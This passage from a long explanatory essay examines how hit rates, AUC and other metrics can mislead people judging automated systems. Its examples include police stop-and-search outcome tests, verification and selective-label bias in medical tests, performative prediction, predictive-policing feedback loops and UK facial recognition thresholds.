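The hit rate and the marginal hit rate would both stay at 100% throughout, so an official could not tell from either one that the threshold was too low.

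Most real systems fall between this office and a camera whose mistakes never lead to arrests. If the office counts payments, and half of the people wrongly penalized pay to avoid a dispute, the yield on wrong targets is 50%. The loose setting would then bring in hundreds of payments from innocent people, and the office could describe them all as uncontested.

### When there are more alerts than officers

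So far, officers have acted on every alert. Suppose instead that they have time for only 200 stops. At the tight setting, they can respond to all 80 alerts and make 35.5 arrests. At the loose setting, there are 1,089 alerts, and responding to a random 200 of them leads to about 17 arrests. Officers also stop 17 people on the watchlist, compared with 70 at the tight setting, because mistaken alerts take up most of their time.

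With a fixed number of officers, loosening the threshold too far therefore lowers the arrest total. In this example, the loose setting produces more arrests than the tight one only if the force can make more than about 400 stops. An official who wanted the highest total would loosen the threshold only until the officers were fully occupied.

The result changes if officers can take the strongest matches first. They would then respond to every alert that the tight setting would have produced and spend the remaining 120 stops on weaker ones. At a marginal hit rate of 6%, this would bring the total to about 43 arrests. A fraud investigator can easily work through the strongest cases first, because the other files can be reviewed later. An officer in the street can't wait for a better match, because the person who triggered the alert is walking away.

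Capacity is not an obstacle if software carries out the action. A system that sends penalty notices or removes posts can handle 1,089 alerts as easily as 80, so its operators don't see the fall in the total that would have warned a police commander.

### Averages can hide weak additions

In the worked example, the hit rate falls so steeply that any competent manager would question it, but a smaller change is harder to notice. Suppose the force chooses a threshold with a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 0.05%. The software produces 125 alerts, and officers make 40 arrests, a hit rate of 32%. A commander could truthfully say that nearly one stop in three ends in an arrest. But compared with the tight setting, the force has made 45 extra stops for 4.5 extra arrests, a marginal hit rate of only 10%.

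Economists have long struggled with this difference between averages and margins because it undermines a popular test for discrimination. If a bank lends to a smaller share of black applicants than white ones, outsiders can't easily tell whether the bank is prejudiced or the applicants' finances differ. The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which compares repayment rates instead. If black borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the bank has probably been requiring more of them before it will lend.

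Researchers apply the same reasoning to police searches, counting a search as a success if it finds contraband such as drugs or weapons. If searches of black drivers succeed less often than searches of white drivers, officers seem to be searching black drivers on weaker suspicion.

*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) illustrates the test's weakness with an example. Suppose white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers can tell which drivers are high-risk, and they search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. They will find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of black drivers, although they apply the same standard to both.

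Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Only the borderline cases, the drivers who were just suspicious enough to search, reveal the standard that officers apply. The hit rate also includes drivers well beyond the borderline, whose number depends on the drivers, not on the officers. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), a paper about bias on the jobs network LinkedIn, describes the same problem in hiring, where the average performance of the people an employer hires depends on both the employer's standard and how qualified the applicants were.

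Simoiu and colleagues also describe two imaginary towns with identical statistics. In each, police search 71% of "red" drivers and 64% of "blue" drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. Officers in one town search red drivers on weaker suspicion than blue drivers, and officers in the other do the reverse. No one could use these figures to tell which town is which, because inferring the standard requires knowing how suspicion is spread among the drivers.

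To get around this, the researchers built a statistical model to estimate the spread of suspicion and officers' threshold for searching a driver. In their model, the threshold is the chance of finding contraband on the least suspicious driver officers still search, so it is the marginal hit rate for a very small loosening. They applied the model to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014.

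| Drivers | Share searched | Hit rate | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The hit rates for white and black drivers are close, at 32% and 29%, but the estimated threshold for black drivers is less than half that for white drivers. In Raleigh, the state capital, searches of black drivers succeeded more often than searches of white drivers (16% against 13%), yet the model estimated a lower threshold for black drivers (6% against 9%). One likely reason is that officers more often reported seeing contraband before they searched black drivers. These easy finds would have raised the average hit rate and hidden the searches made on weaker evidence.

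The researchers also calculated that lowering the threshold for black drivers by five percentage points in every department would more than triple the number searched. If the statewide average threshold of 7% is a rough guide, the added searches would find contraband between 2% and 7% of the time. For every 1,000 black drivers stopped, officers now carry out 54 searches and find contraband about 16 times. Another 108 searches would add between two and eight finds.

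These thresholds are estimates that depend on assumptions about how suspicion is spread. Goel, who helped devise the method, later noted with Gaebler in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) that its results are sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone can't settle them. Researchers still rely on the method widely, and *The Cross-Context Threshold Test* (2026) calls it a leading method for policing data. The 7% figure is less certain than the general finding that a respectable average can be well above a weak margin.

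National figures allow a cruder estimate that needs no model. The London Economic reported that police in England and Wales increased their searches from 282,231 in the year to March 2018 to 383,629 in the following year, when they made 58,876 arrests. The Home Office puts the arrest rate in the earlier year at 17.1%, which implies about 48,000 arrests. The police therefore gained some 10,600 arrests from 101,000 extra searches, a marginal hit rate of about 10%. The overall rate fell only from 17% to 15%, which looks much less worrying. (This assumes that the original searches would have gone on producing arrests at the old rate, and nobody can check that.)

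More searches don't always mean a lower hit rate. The Metropolitan Police's *Record stop and search find rate helps Met remove thousands of weapons* (August 2026) reported that 36% of London searches in July had found weapons, drugs or other evidence of offending. The campaign group StopWatch objected in *A critique of new 'highs' in Met stop-search figures* (2026) that the force had not published the full data and was on course to carry out 20% more searches than the year before.

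Loosening the threshold alone would lower the find rate as searches increased. Here both rose, so officers may well have become better at choosing whom to search. But we can't tell from the average how the additional searches turned out. If officers improved to a 40% find rate on the searches they would have made anyway, and for every 100 of those made 20 more with a find rate of only 16%, the overall rate would be 36%.

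### When the hit rate doesn't fall

Economists usually assume that officers search the most suspicious people first, so each further search is less likely to succeed. *Racial Profiling Without Efficiency Gains* (Feigenberg and Miller, 2020) calls this the typical presumption and tests it on Texas highway patrol troopers. The published version, *Would Eliminating Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Have Efficiency Costs?*, reports that troopers' search rates were unrelated to the share of their searches that found contraband. The study suggests that troopers had limited ability to tell which drivers were more likely to be carrying contraband.

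The same thing could happen with a poor AI system. If its scores were random, the true and false positive rates would be equal at every threshold. In the worked example, officers would arrest 5% of the people they stopped whether the software flagged a hundred people or ten thousand. A manager might take the steady hit rate as a sign that loosening was harmless, even though the software had never been useful.

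A steady hit rate is therefore good news only if it is well above what random stops would produce. A hit rate of 5% is 50 times the random rate if random stops yield 0.1%, but no better than random if they yield 5%. The Texas figures for troopers' searches don't include this comparison.

### Measures that resist loosening

Loosening the threshold doesn't raise the hit rate as long as the added alerts succeed less often than the existing ones and the action taken on an alert isn't itself counted as a success. The drawback is that a force can raise its hit rate by tightening the threshold too far. In the example, a force that issued alerts only for near-perfect matches might find five of its 100 targets, and its hit rate would approach 50%, higher than at the tight setting that finds 70.

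The hit rate is more informative when considered together with the number of alerts. Gaebler and Goel proved that, under one assumption about the two groups being compared, such a pair of measures can show that they are held to different standards. For example, if a bank lends to a smaller share of one group and that group's borrowers repay more often, the bank must be holding that group to a higher standard. Either fact alone can mislead, but at least one must point in the right direction, so both are right when they agree. The researchers applied this test to 2.8 million police stops by 56 agencies in California and found widespread discrimination in searches of black and Hispanic people.

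An auditor could use the same reasoning to compare two months of alerts from a system whose owner won't disclose the threshold. If the second month has more alerts per person examined and a lower hit rate, the owner has probably loosened the threshold. Moving the van to a street with more people on the watchlist would instead raise both figures, as in the earlier example, and the auditor couldn't tell from that whether the threshold had changed.

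The assumption is that, as the chance of success rises, the share of cases from one of the two months steadily rises or steadily falls. This can fail if cases are much easier to sort in one month than in the other. Gaebler and Goel give an example in which a bank applies the same 50% standard to two groups but lends to 50% of one and 38% of the other, with repayment rates of 62% and 67%. The test would wrongly find a double standard. For the auditor, the obvious danger is a software update between the two months, since better software sorts people more sharply.

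A force could also stop counting arrests unrelated to the alert. If it counted only people on the watchlist whom officers arrested for the reason they were listed, s₀ would be zero by definition and loosening could never raise the count by more than a factor of 1/TPR. The Home Office already separates search results in this way. Of section 60 searches, 3.1% had an outcome linked to the reason for the search and 6.6% had an unlinked one, so about two-thirds of the apparent successes were not what the police were looking for.

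This works only if someone records the reason for the arrest accurately. The Home Office warns that some forces enter the reason for the search by default. If a camera operator did the same, the arrest of the stranger with a knife would again count as a success for the software.

Another option is to subtract a penalty for each stop. Suppose a force values one arrest as highly as sparing ten people a stop, and so subtracts a tenth of a point per stop from its arrest total. The tight setting scores 27.5, the loose one scores −14, and stopping everyone scores −4,955. Loosening the threshold raises this score only while more than 10% of the additional stops lead to arrests. The penalty has to be higher than the rate at which random stops lead to arrests. At one point per 50 stops, or 2%, the loose setting would score 73, the tight one 34, and stopping everyone 3,045. Someone also has to set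 the penalty before seeing the results, or an official who wants to loosen the threshold can lower the penalty.

The most direct check is to measure the marginal hit rate. The force would record each alert's score and outcome, then calculate the hit rate among the lowest-scoring alerts that officers acted on. If that rate was little better than the rate for random stops, the threshold would be too low, however good the overall hit rate. But this takes a lot of alerts. With 45 stops and a true marginal hit rate of 10%, chance could plausibly give two arrests or seven. A single London deployment usually produces far fewer than 45 alerts.

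None of this would help the benefits office, because deducting a tenth of a point would still leave it nine-tenths of a point for every innocent person it penalised. For any of these measures to work there, the office needs findings of fraud that don't come from its own software.

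## Can the evidence mislead when nobody manipulates it?

An honest official who never changes the threshold can still get badly misleading figures. Doctors and statisticians identified several of the reasons while studying medical tests, decades before police used face-matching software on streets.

### Checking only the flagged cases

Verification bias hides the cases a system misses. If benefits investigators open only the files their software flags, the software's true positive rate will appear to be 100%, whether it flagged 80 of 100 frauds or only eight.

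People usually check a few unflagged cases too, which makes the error smaller but harder to notice. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) give a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer and only a biopsy can determine who has it.

| | Biopsy finds cancer | Biopsy finds none | No biopsy | Total |
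|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Normal scan | 5 | 35 | 360 | 400 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a true positive rate of 91%. But most patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, while only a tenth of those with normal scans did, so most of the missed cancers are probably among the 360 who did not.

In 1983 the statisticians Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a simple correction. It treats the unchecked patients as if they resembled the checked patients with the same scan result. Two-thirds of the biopsies after an abnormal scan found cancer, which suggests about 67 cancers among all 100 such patients. One in eight of the biopsies after a normal scan found cancer, which suggests 50 among all 400. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%. In symbols:

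corrected true positive rate = n₁p₁ / (n₁p₁ + n₀p₀)

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of flagged and unflagged cases, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of checked cases in each group that were real targets. The same method lowers the estimated false positive rate from 42% to 9%. The uncorrected figures made the scan look sensitive but prone to false alarms, when it was actually insensitive and raised few false alarms.

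The correction assumes that only the scan result affected who had a biopsy. That is often doubtful, because a doctor who orders a biopsy after a normal scan usually has a reason, such as a lump. If the other 360 patients had no such symptoms and only 2% of them had cancer, the true positive rate would be about 85%, and the corrected figure would be further from the truth than the original 91%. Checking a random sample of unflagged cases would satisfy the assumption.

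The correction is also sensitive to small changes in the data, because p₀ often depends on a handful of people. Cronin and Vickers show that if the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected rate would be 77%. It would be 87% with one cancer and 100% with none. They found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected rate of 100%, and calculated that one missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

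They also simulated a screening programme with 5,000 people, about a tenth of whom had the definitive test. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a test gives a randomly chosen sick person a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The true AUC was 0.75, but when they repeated the definitive testing five times, the corrected values ranged from 0.55 to 0.85. They estimated that the study was about as precise as one in which 100 patients all had the definitive test.

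Nobody can apply the correction to London's cameras, because the deleted data leave no checked cases from which to calculate p₀. The share of alerts that are correct is more reliable. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, that kind of figure stays unbiased as long as who gets checked depends only on the test result.

Researchers have often overlooked this bias in their own work. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review in which Greenes and Begg found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980.

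### Letting the checker see the alert

Checking every case doesn't help if the checkers rely on the system's output to decide them. Suppose software flags 100 of 1,000 benefit claims, and an investigator reads all 1,000 files. Among the flagged files, 30 are clearly fraudulent, 30 are clearly honest and 40 are unclear. Among the unflagged files, 860 are clearly honest and 40 are unclear. Half of the unclear files in each group are fraudulent.

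The software has therefore caught 50 of 70 frauds, or 71%. But the investigator can see which files the software flagged and, when in doubt, follows its classification. The investigator records 70 frauds among the flagged files and none among the others, so the software's true positive rate appears to be 100%, and its false positive rate appears to be 3% rather than 5%. The investigator has been diligent and honest, and might even be right to treat the flag as a clue when deciding a single case, but it is a mistake to use those decisions to measure the software's accuracy.

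This is incorporation bias in a broad sense. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* uses the term more narrowly, for cases where the result is formally part of the "true" answer, as when doctors' decisions to operate serve as proof of disease and the doctors used the scan to decide. If the checker has merely seen the result and may look harder for disease because of it, the paper calls this diagnostic review bias. In practice, there is no sharp line between the two.

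American police have relied on studies with this problem. Kane (2013), in *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation*, examined research on officers trained to recognise drivers impaired by drugs. The officer names a type of drug, and a laboratory then tests the driver's blood or urine. A positive test shows that a drug is present, but traces can remain for hours or days after the effects wear off. Supporters of the method argued that an officer who named the right drug must have seen real impairment, which made the officer's opinion part of the evidence for its own correctness.

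Kane's less impressive explanation for the correct guesses is that officers could ask drivers what they had taken. In one of the studies, drivers made 434 confessions and officers made 682 drug predictions, so up to 64% of the predictions may have followed a confession.

Hiding the system's output from the checker removes this bias, but the checker can still be wrong. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* separates the two issues for software that detects inflammation around the roots of teeth on X-rays. If dentists set the "true" answers by reading the same X-rays, the test can show only that the software agrees with dentists, and both may miss the same disease. A three-dimensional scan, read by someone who hasn't seen the X-ray, is independent evidence, though it still misses about one case in ten.

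London's officers are somewhere in between. They compare two faces that the software has already paired, which can make them more likely to see a likeness. But when they stop the person and check identity documents, they get information that doesn't come from the software.

### Outcomes that never happen

Some outcomes happen only if somebody first makes a particular decision, unlike a missed cancer, which exists whether or not anyone looks for it. A bank can't learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a court can't learn whether a defendant it kept in jail would have committed a crime before trial. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. A "label" is a known outcome that people use to train or grade software.

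D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the problem while advising a company that made very small loans. When a loan officer accepted an applicant the software would have rejected, the company could check whether that person repaid. When the officer rejected an applicant the software would have accepted, no loan was made, so the company had no repayment record to check.

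Suppose loan officers accept 600 of 1,000 applicants and 60 of them default, a rate of 10%. Software would have accepted 700 people: 550 of the same borrowers, 40 of whom defaulted, and 150 whom the officers turned down. If all 150 would have repaid, the software's default rate is 40 out of 700, or 6%. If none would have, it is 190 out of 700, or 27%. The lender's records are complete and accurate, but they can't show whether the software is better than the officers.

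The evidence supports only a range of answers, and that range is wide where the software is more generous than past practice. D'Amour explains a method by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues that narrows the range with a trial that randomly selects which cases come with the software's advice. The trial can measure how much the advice improves the officers' decisions, but it still gives only a range for software deciding alone.

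When some outcomes are missing, the known cases can show the opposite of what is true across all cases, as a recent study of heart disease found. Doctors often confirm a blocked heart artery by threading a tube into the heart, and they do this only for patients they already suspect of having one. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 patients have abnormal electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), and 30% of them have a blocked artery. Doctors test a random half and find blockages in 30% of those tested. Another 1,000 patients have normal ECGs, and only 50 of them (5%) have blockages. Doctors test just the 80 with the most alarming symptoms and find 40 blockages, or 50%. The test results therefore make blockages look more common in patients with normal ECGs, when they are actually six times as common in patients with abnormal ones.

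Among tested patients, a normal ECG looks like a worse sign than an abnormal one. Software trained only on tested patients would therefore wrongly rank untested patients with normal ECGs as higher risk than those with abnormal ECGs. Among untested patients, 30% of those with abnormal ECGs have a blockage, compared with about 1% of those with normal ones.

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three AI models on emergency patients who had undergone the invasive test, to predict which of them would receive a stent or bypass. The models did this fairly well, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77. The researchers then applied the models to untested patients and compared their predictions with who died or had another major cardiac event within 30 days. The AUCs were 0.38 to 0.48, worse than chance.

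The researchers had to measure a different outcome in the untested group, which could explain some of the fall but is unlikely to explain all of it. A model they trained to detect a type of blockage that shows up clearly on ECGs ranked the same untested patients well on the same outcome, with an AUC of 0.71. A model trained on unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, ranked them very badly. Of the patients it scored as safest, 34% had a major event, compared with 6% of those it scored as most at risk.

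In a simulation, Schubert and colleagues also tried to correct the problem by giving more weight to the kinds of patients doctors rarely tested. This failed when they based the weights only on information available to the model, but worked when they used patients' true chances of being tested, which included the effect of symptoms hidden from the model. The Begg and Greenes correction has the same weakness because it also requires knowing why people checked the cases they did.

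### Predictions that change the outcome

So far the predictions have affected only what people know. In performative prediction they also affect what happens. Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in 2020. Let θ be a model and D(θ) the population as it becomes once people use that model. The loss ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is, and the performative risk is the model's average loss in the population it has produced:

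R(θ) = average of ℓ(x, y, θ) over cases (x, y) from D(θ)

A model is stable if no other model would do better on the data it has produced, so its owner can retrain it on fresh data and get the same model back. A model is optimal if it has the lowest risk when each model is evaluated on the population it would itself produce, and a stable model can be far from the optimal one.

Suppose a lender forecasts a single default rate for all its borrowers and charges more interest when the forecast is higher. At a forecast of zero, 10% of borrowers default. Each percentage point added to the forecast raises the default rate by half a point, because some people can't afford the extra interest. The lender starts at zero, sees 10% default and raises the forecast to 10%. Then 15% default, so the lender raises the forecast to 15%, and 17.5% default. The forecast and the default rate eventually meet at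 20%.

This model is stable, and an auditor would find it perfectly accurate because it predicts that 20% of borrowers will default and 20% do. Yet twice as many people default as would have under the original forecast of zero. The stable forecast is worse even by the lender's own measure. If the loss is the squared gap between the forecast and what each borrower does (1 for a default, 0 for repayment), the average loss is 0.16 at the stable forecast and 0.10 at zero, the optimal forecast.

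An optimal forecast isn't necessarily good for anybody, because the risk measures only forecasting errors. If each percentage point added to the forecast default rate raised the actual rate by 0.9 points, the optimal forecast would be 100%, because every borrower would then default and the lender's forecast would always be right.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) restates a result proved by Perdomo and colleagues, that retraining converges if εβ/γ is less than 1. Here ε measures how strongly the population responds to a change of model, β how strongly the slope of the loss responds to a change in the data, and γ how sharply the loss curves. In the lending example the ratio is 0.5, so each round of retraining halves the remaining gap.

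That proof assumes the owner sees everybody's outcome. Valdrighi and colleagues show how retraining can go wrong when a lender sees outcomes only for the people it accepts. In their example there are two kinds of applicant, all of whom would repay, but the model can favour the smaller group only by scoring the larger one lower. Once the model slightly favours the smaller group, the lender accepts only those people, sees that they all repay, and retrains the model to favour them as strongly as it can. The lender never learns that the other 90% of applicants would also have repaid. This happens even though nobody's behaviour responds to the model. Their remedy is to assume a plausible range for how rejected applicants would have behaved and train against the worst case within it. The resulting model stays within a known distance of the stable one, but a lender with no idea how rejected applicants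 would behave must use a very wide range.

### A harmful model with good scores

The hypothetical cancer centre described earlier combines several of these problems. Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues, in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, use it to work out when a model can harm patients and still score well. The centre used to give radiotherapy to everyone with a certain late-stage cancer. To spare people side effects, it now treats only those with a good predicted chance of surviving six months, which means those with slow-growing tumours, even though radiotherapy works better on fast-growing ones.

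In an invented example of this effect, 100 patients have slow tumours and 100 have fast ones. Radiotherapy doesn't change survival for patients with slow tumours, but raises it from 30% to 50% for those with fast ones.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Survivors, fast tumours | 50 | 30 |
| Total survivors | 120 | 100 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

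Twenty more patients die, and the wider gap between the groups raises the model's AUC.

The formal result covers a deliberately simple setting in which patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, such as whether a tumour grows quickly, and the mix of patients doesn't change. Before the model arrives, doctors treat either everyone or no one; afterwards they treat one group and not the other. If they treat the group with the better forecast, and treatment doesn't lower either group's chance of survival, the AUC can't fall. The policy is harmful whenever it takes treatment away from a group that benefited or gives treatment to a group that is hurt by it. Neither condition depends on how accurate the model was on past data, so excellent results before deployment don't rule out harm. In numerical experiments, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without unusually strong treatment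 effects.

A falling AUC can be a good sign. When doctors act on a hospital's warning in time, they can prevent the outcome it predicted, which makes the warning look wrong. Under the same assumptions, someone who knows both the old and new policies can tell what a rise or fall in AUC means.

| Before | After | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | Only the best forecasts treated | Harm | Benefit |
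| No one treated | Only the best forecasts treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone treated | Only the highest risks treated | Benefit | Harm |
| No one treated | Only the highest risks treated | Harm | Benefit |

The researchers offer this as a way to look back at a model that a hospital adopted without proper testing. They don't recommend it for judging new models, and it may not be valid when there are more than two kinds of patient.

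The AUC measures only whether a model ranks patients correctly. A calibration check tests whether, for example, 50% of the patients with a 50% survival forecast survive. It would have caught the problem here, because only 30% of the fast-tumour patients now survive. But a useful model must also fail this check. The researchers prove that a model can stay calibrated after deployment only if it changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference.

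A hospital that sees poor calibration will tend to retrain the model. The new model would forecast 30% survival for patients with fast tumours, doctors would keep withholding radiotherapy from them, and 30% of them would survive. The model would then be stable and perfectly calibrated, with a high AUC, but 20 extra people would die in every 200.

The harm may continue after the reason for the original policy is gone. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a hospital that uses ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, but denies it to patients whose forecast chance of survival is below 10%. These might include patients who have had stem-cell transplants. If the technology improved enough to save them, the hospital wouldn't find out, because none of them would be on the machine.

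The researchers note that American and European medical regulators plan to monitor AI mainly by its predictive performance, which can't rule out this kind of harm. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue more broadly that institutions should evaluate a predictive system as a change of policy, by its effect on decisions and on people's lives. This is harder than calculating an AUC, but in the cancer example it means counting the patients who survive.

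### Patrols that find crime where they go

Police software that forecasts where crime will occur can mislead its users through repetition alone. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, and its colour shows whether the crime was in neighbourhood A or B. Every day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching neighbourhood. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

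Suppose a patrol has the same chance of finding a crime in either neighbourhood, and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The long-run share of patrols going to A is then equally likely to be any figure from 0 to 100%, rather than settling at the half one would hope for. Early luck determines that share, and the records then seem to justify it.

If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, the outcome is no longer random, and B eventually gets practically all the patrols. When the urn is evenly balanced, 1,000 patrols will find about 50 crimes in A and 55 in B. B then gets slightly more than half of the next patrols, which find still more of the crime there, and nothing counteracts the shift. A police chief looking at the records would see nearly all the crime in B and conclude that the forecasts were excellent.

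Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. Of the two areas with the most recorded incidents, the busier should have received 56.7% of the patrols but ended up with all of them. This was a simulation of two areas at a time, not a record of what any police force did.

Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because people in A can call the police even when no patrol is there. If reported and discovered crimes carry equal weight, the researchers' formula gives B about 54% of the patrols in the 10% and 11% case, close to the correct 52%. In the Oakland example, the busier area gets about 60%. The remaining error comes from the discovered crimes, which still depend on where the officers went. The calculation also assumes that patrols don't affect how often residents call, which the researchers doubt.

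The proposed correction discards discovered crimes in proportion to how often patrols visit. Suppose neighbourhoods A and B have equal crime, but A gets 900 of 1,000 patrols. If each patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime, officers find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The police then drop 90% of the records from A and 10% from B, which leaves nine in each. Dividing each neighbourhood's discovered crimes by its number of patrols also shows that crime is equal, without discarding data. Reported crimes don't need this adjustment.

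The researchers tested the correction on PredPol, a forecasting program that the Los Angeles police used. In simulations, the correction kept patrol shares around the correct level, though they remained noisy. Without it, the shares swung widely from run to run and didn't settle at that level. A police force could apply the correction without access to the program's inner workings, because it changes only the input data.

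The correction works only if patrols find crime at a rate that reflects how much there is. If officers in area A search people more readily than officers in area B, they will find more drugs per patrol even if drug use is equal in both areas, and the correction will not remove that difference from the data.

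## What happened when facial recognition was judged by leads and arrests?

In 2024 British police chiefs made a facial recognition system stricter to reduce its bias. They reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that the system was giving them fewer leads.

The system searches the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs, taken when police detain people. An officer with a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a shop's security camera, submits it as a "probe image". The software returns a list of the people in the database who look most like the suspect, leaving out anyone whose score is below the threshold. A trained operator looks through the list and passes any convincing match to an investigator. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports about 25,000 searches a month and describes the results as intelligence, not evidence.

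*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by the journalists Wilding and Boffey, is based on internal documents. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that a National Physical Laboratory test had found the software more likely to suggest the wrong person when the probe image showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the country's forces, ordered a higher match threshold. This greatly reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now "returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed the decision.

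At 25,000 searches a month, that is a fall from 14,000 searches with a possible match to 3,500. The forces said they had lost "investigative leads", but the software reports a possible match whenever a score is high enough. With no threshold, nearly every search would return somebody, even when the suspect had never been arrested. The number of leads is therefore more like the benefits office's count of its own penalty notices than a count of arrests.

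### What the laboratory measured

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the results for this software, which Cognitec makes. The testers used photographs of the same 401 recruits who had walked past the police cameras in 2022, and a database of about 180,000 images, nearly all police custody photographs. They ran 3,513 searches for people in the database to measure how often the software returned the right person (the true positive rate), and 3,914 for people who were not in it to measure how often it returned anybody (the false positive rate).

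| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | False positive rate, Black women | False positive rate, white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 8.4% |

(These scores are on Cognitec's own scale, so London's live cameras, which run different software at 0.64, are not necessarily looser.)

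At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women. A false match harms somebody in the database, usually of the same sex and ethnic group as the unknown suspect in the probe image. The matched person may become a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with.

Even at the strictest setting, 0.90, error rates differed by race. The software matched nobody wrongly, but it missed 17% of the Black men who were in the database and only 1% of the Asian men.

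Suppose police run 1,000 searches and 300 of the suspects are in the database. The laboratory's rates would give these results:

| Threshold | Correct matches | Searches returning only wrong people | Share of searches returning a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 276 | 0 | 28% |
| 0.85 | 292 | 1 | 29% |
| 0.80 | 297 | 19 | 32% |
| 0.75 | 299 | 92 | 39% |
| 0.70 | 299 | 228 | 53% |

Lowering the match threshold from 0.90 to 0.70 raises the share of searches that return a match from 28% to 53%, but the share that return a correct match rises only from 28% to 30%. About 24 of the 252 extra matches are correct.

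Nearly all of that benefit comes from the first reductions in the threshold. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.85 adds 16 correct matches and one wrong one. Lowering it from 0.75 to 0.70 adds about 137 matches, of which perhaps one is correct. A police chief using a threshold of 0.90 would have good reason to lower it slightly, but these figures would not justify lowering it to 0.70.

The example exaggerates the inflation in one respect, because the laboratory tested similar numbers of people from each ethnic group, whereas most people police arrest are white men, the group with the fewest false matches. When the laboratory reweighted its results to match arrest figures, the false positive rate at 0.70 fell to about 13%. In the example, 39% of searches would then return a match instead of 53%. The reweighting reduces Black women's share of the average but does not lower their risk of a false match.

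### What the forces may have lost

Police often have much worse pictures than the laboratory did. The laboratory's photographs of its recruits were in focus, with the eyes about 200 pixels apart. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that when the police inspectorate for England and Wales examined these searches in 2026, it found officers uploading blurred images and images with several faces in them. The stored photographs can be poor too. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches* cites an official review that found a "sizeable portion" of images collected between 2019 and 2024 unusable for the purpose. A blurred picture lowers the right person's score, so a strict threshold can remove many correct matches.

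The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the laboratory's, and each added photograph is another chance for a false match. If every photograph carried the same independent risk, a false positive rate of 0.2% would grow to about 19%. This calculation is crude, but it shows why a threshold that looks safe in the test might not be safe in use.

With this much uncertainty, the fall from 56% to 14% fits very different stories. The table gives two invented ones, per 100 searches.

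| | Mostly clear pictures | Mostly poor pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects who are in the database | 15 | 40 |
| Correct matches, low threshold | 15 | 36 |
| Wrong matches, low threshold | 41 | 20 |
| Correct matches, high threshold | 14 | 14 |
| Wrong matches, high threshold | 0 | 0 |

When most pictures are clear, the higher threshold removes 41 wrong matches and one correct one, so the police's complaint is hard to defend. When most are poor, it removes 20 wrong matches and 22 correct ones. Some of those 22 could be of rapists or murderers, so the complaint is reasonable. In both cases the share of searches returning a match falls from 56% to 14%.

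To find out which story was more accurate, the police needed to count the matches that led to a confirmed identification before and after the change. Wilding and Boffey quote figures only for possible matches.

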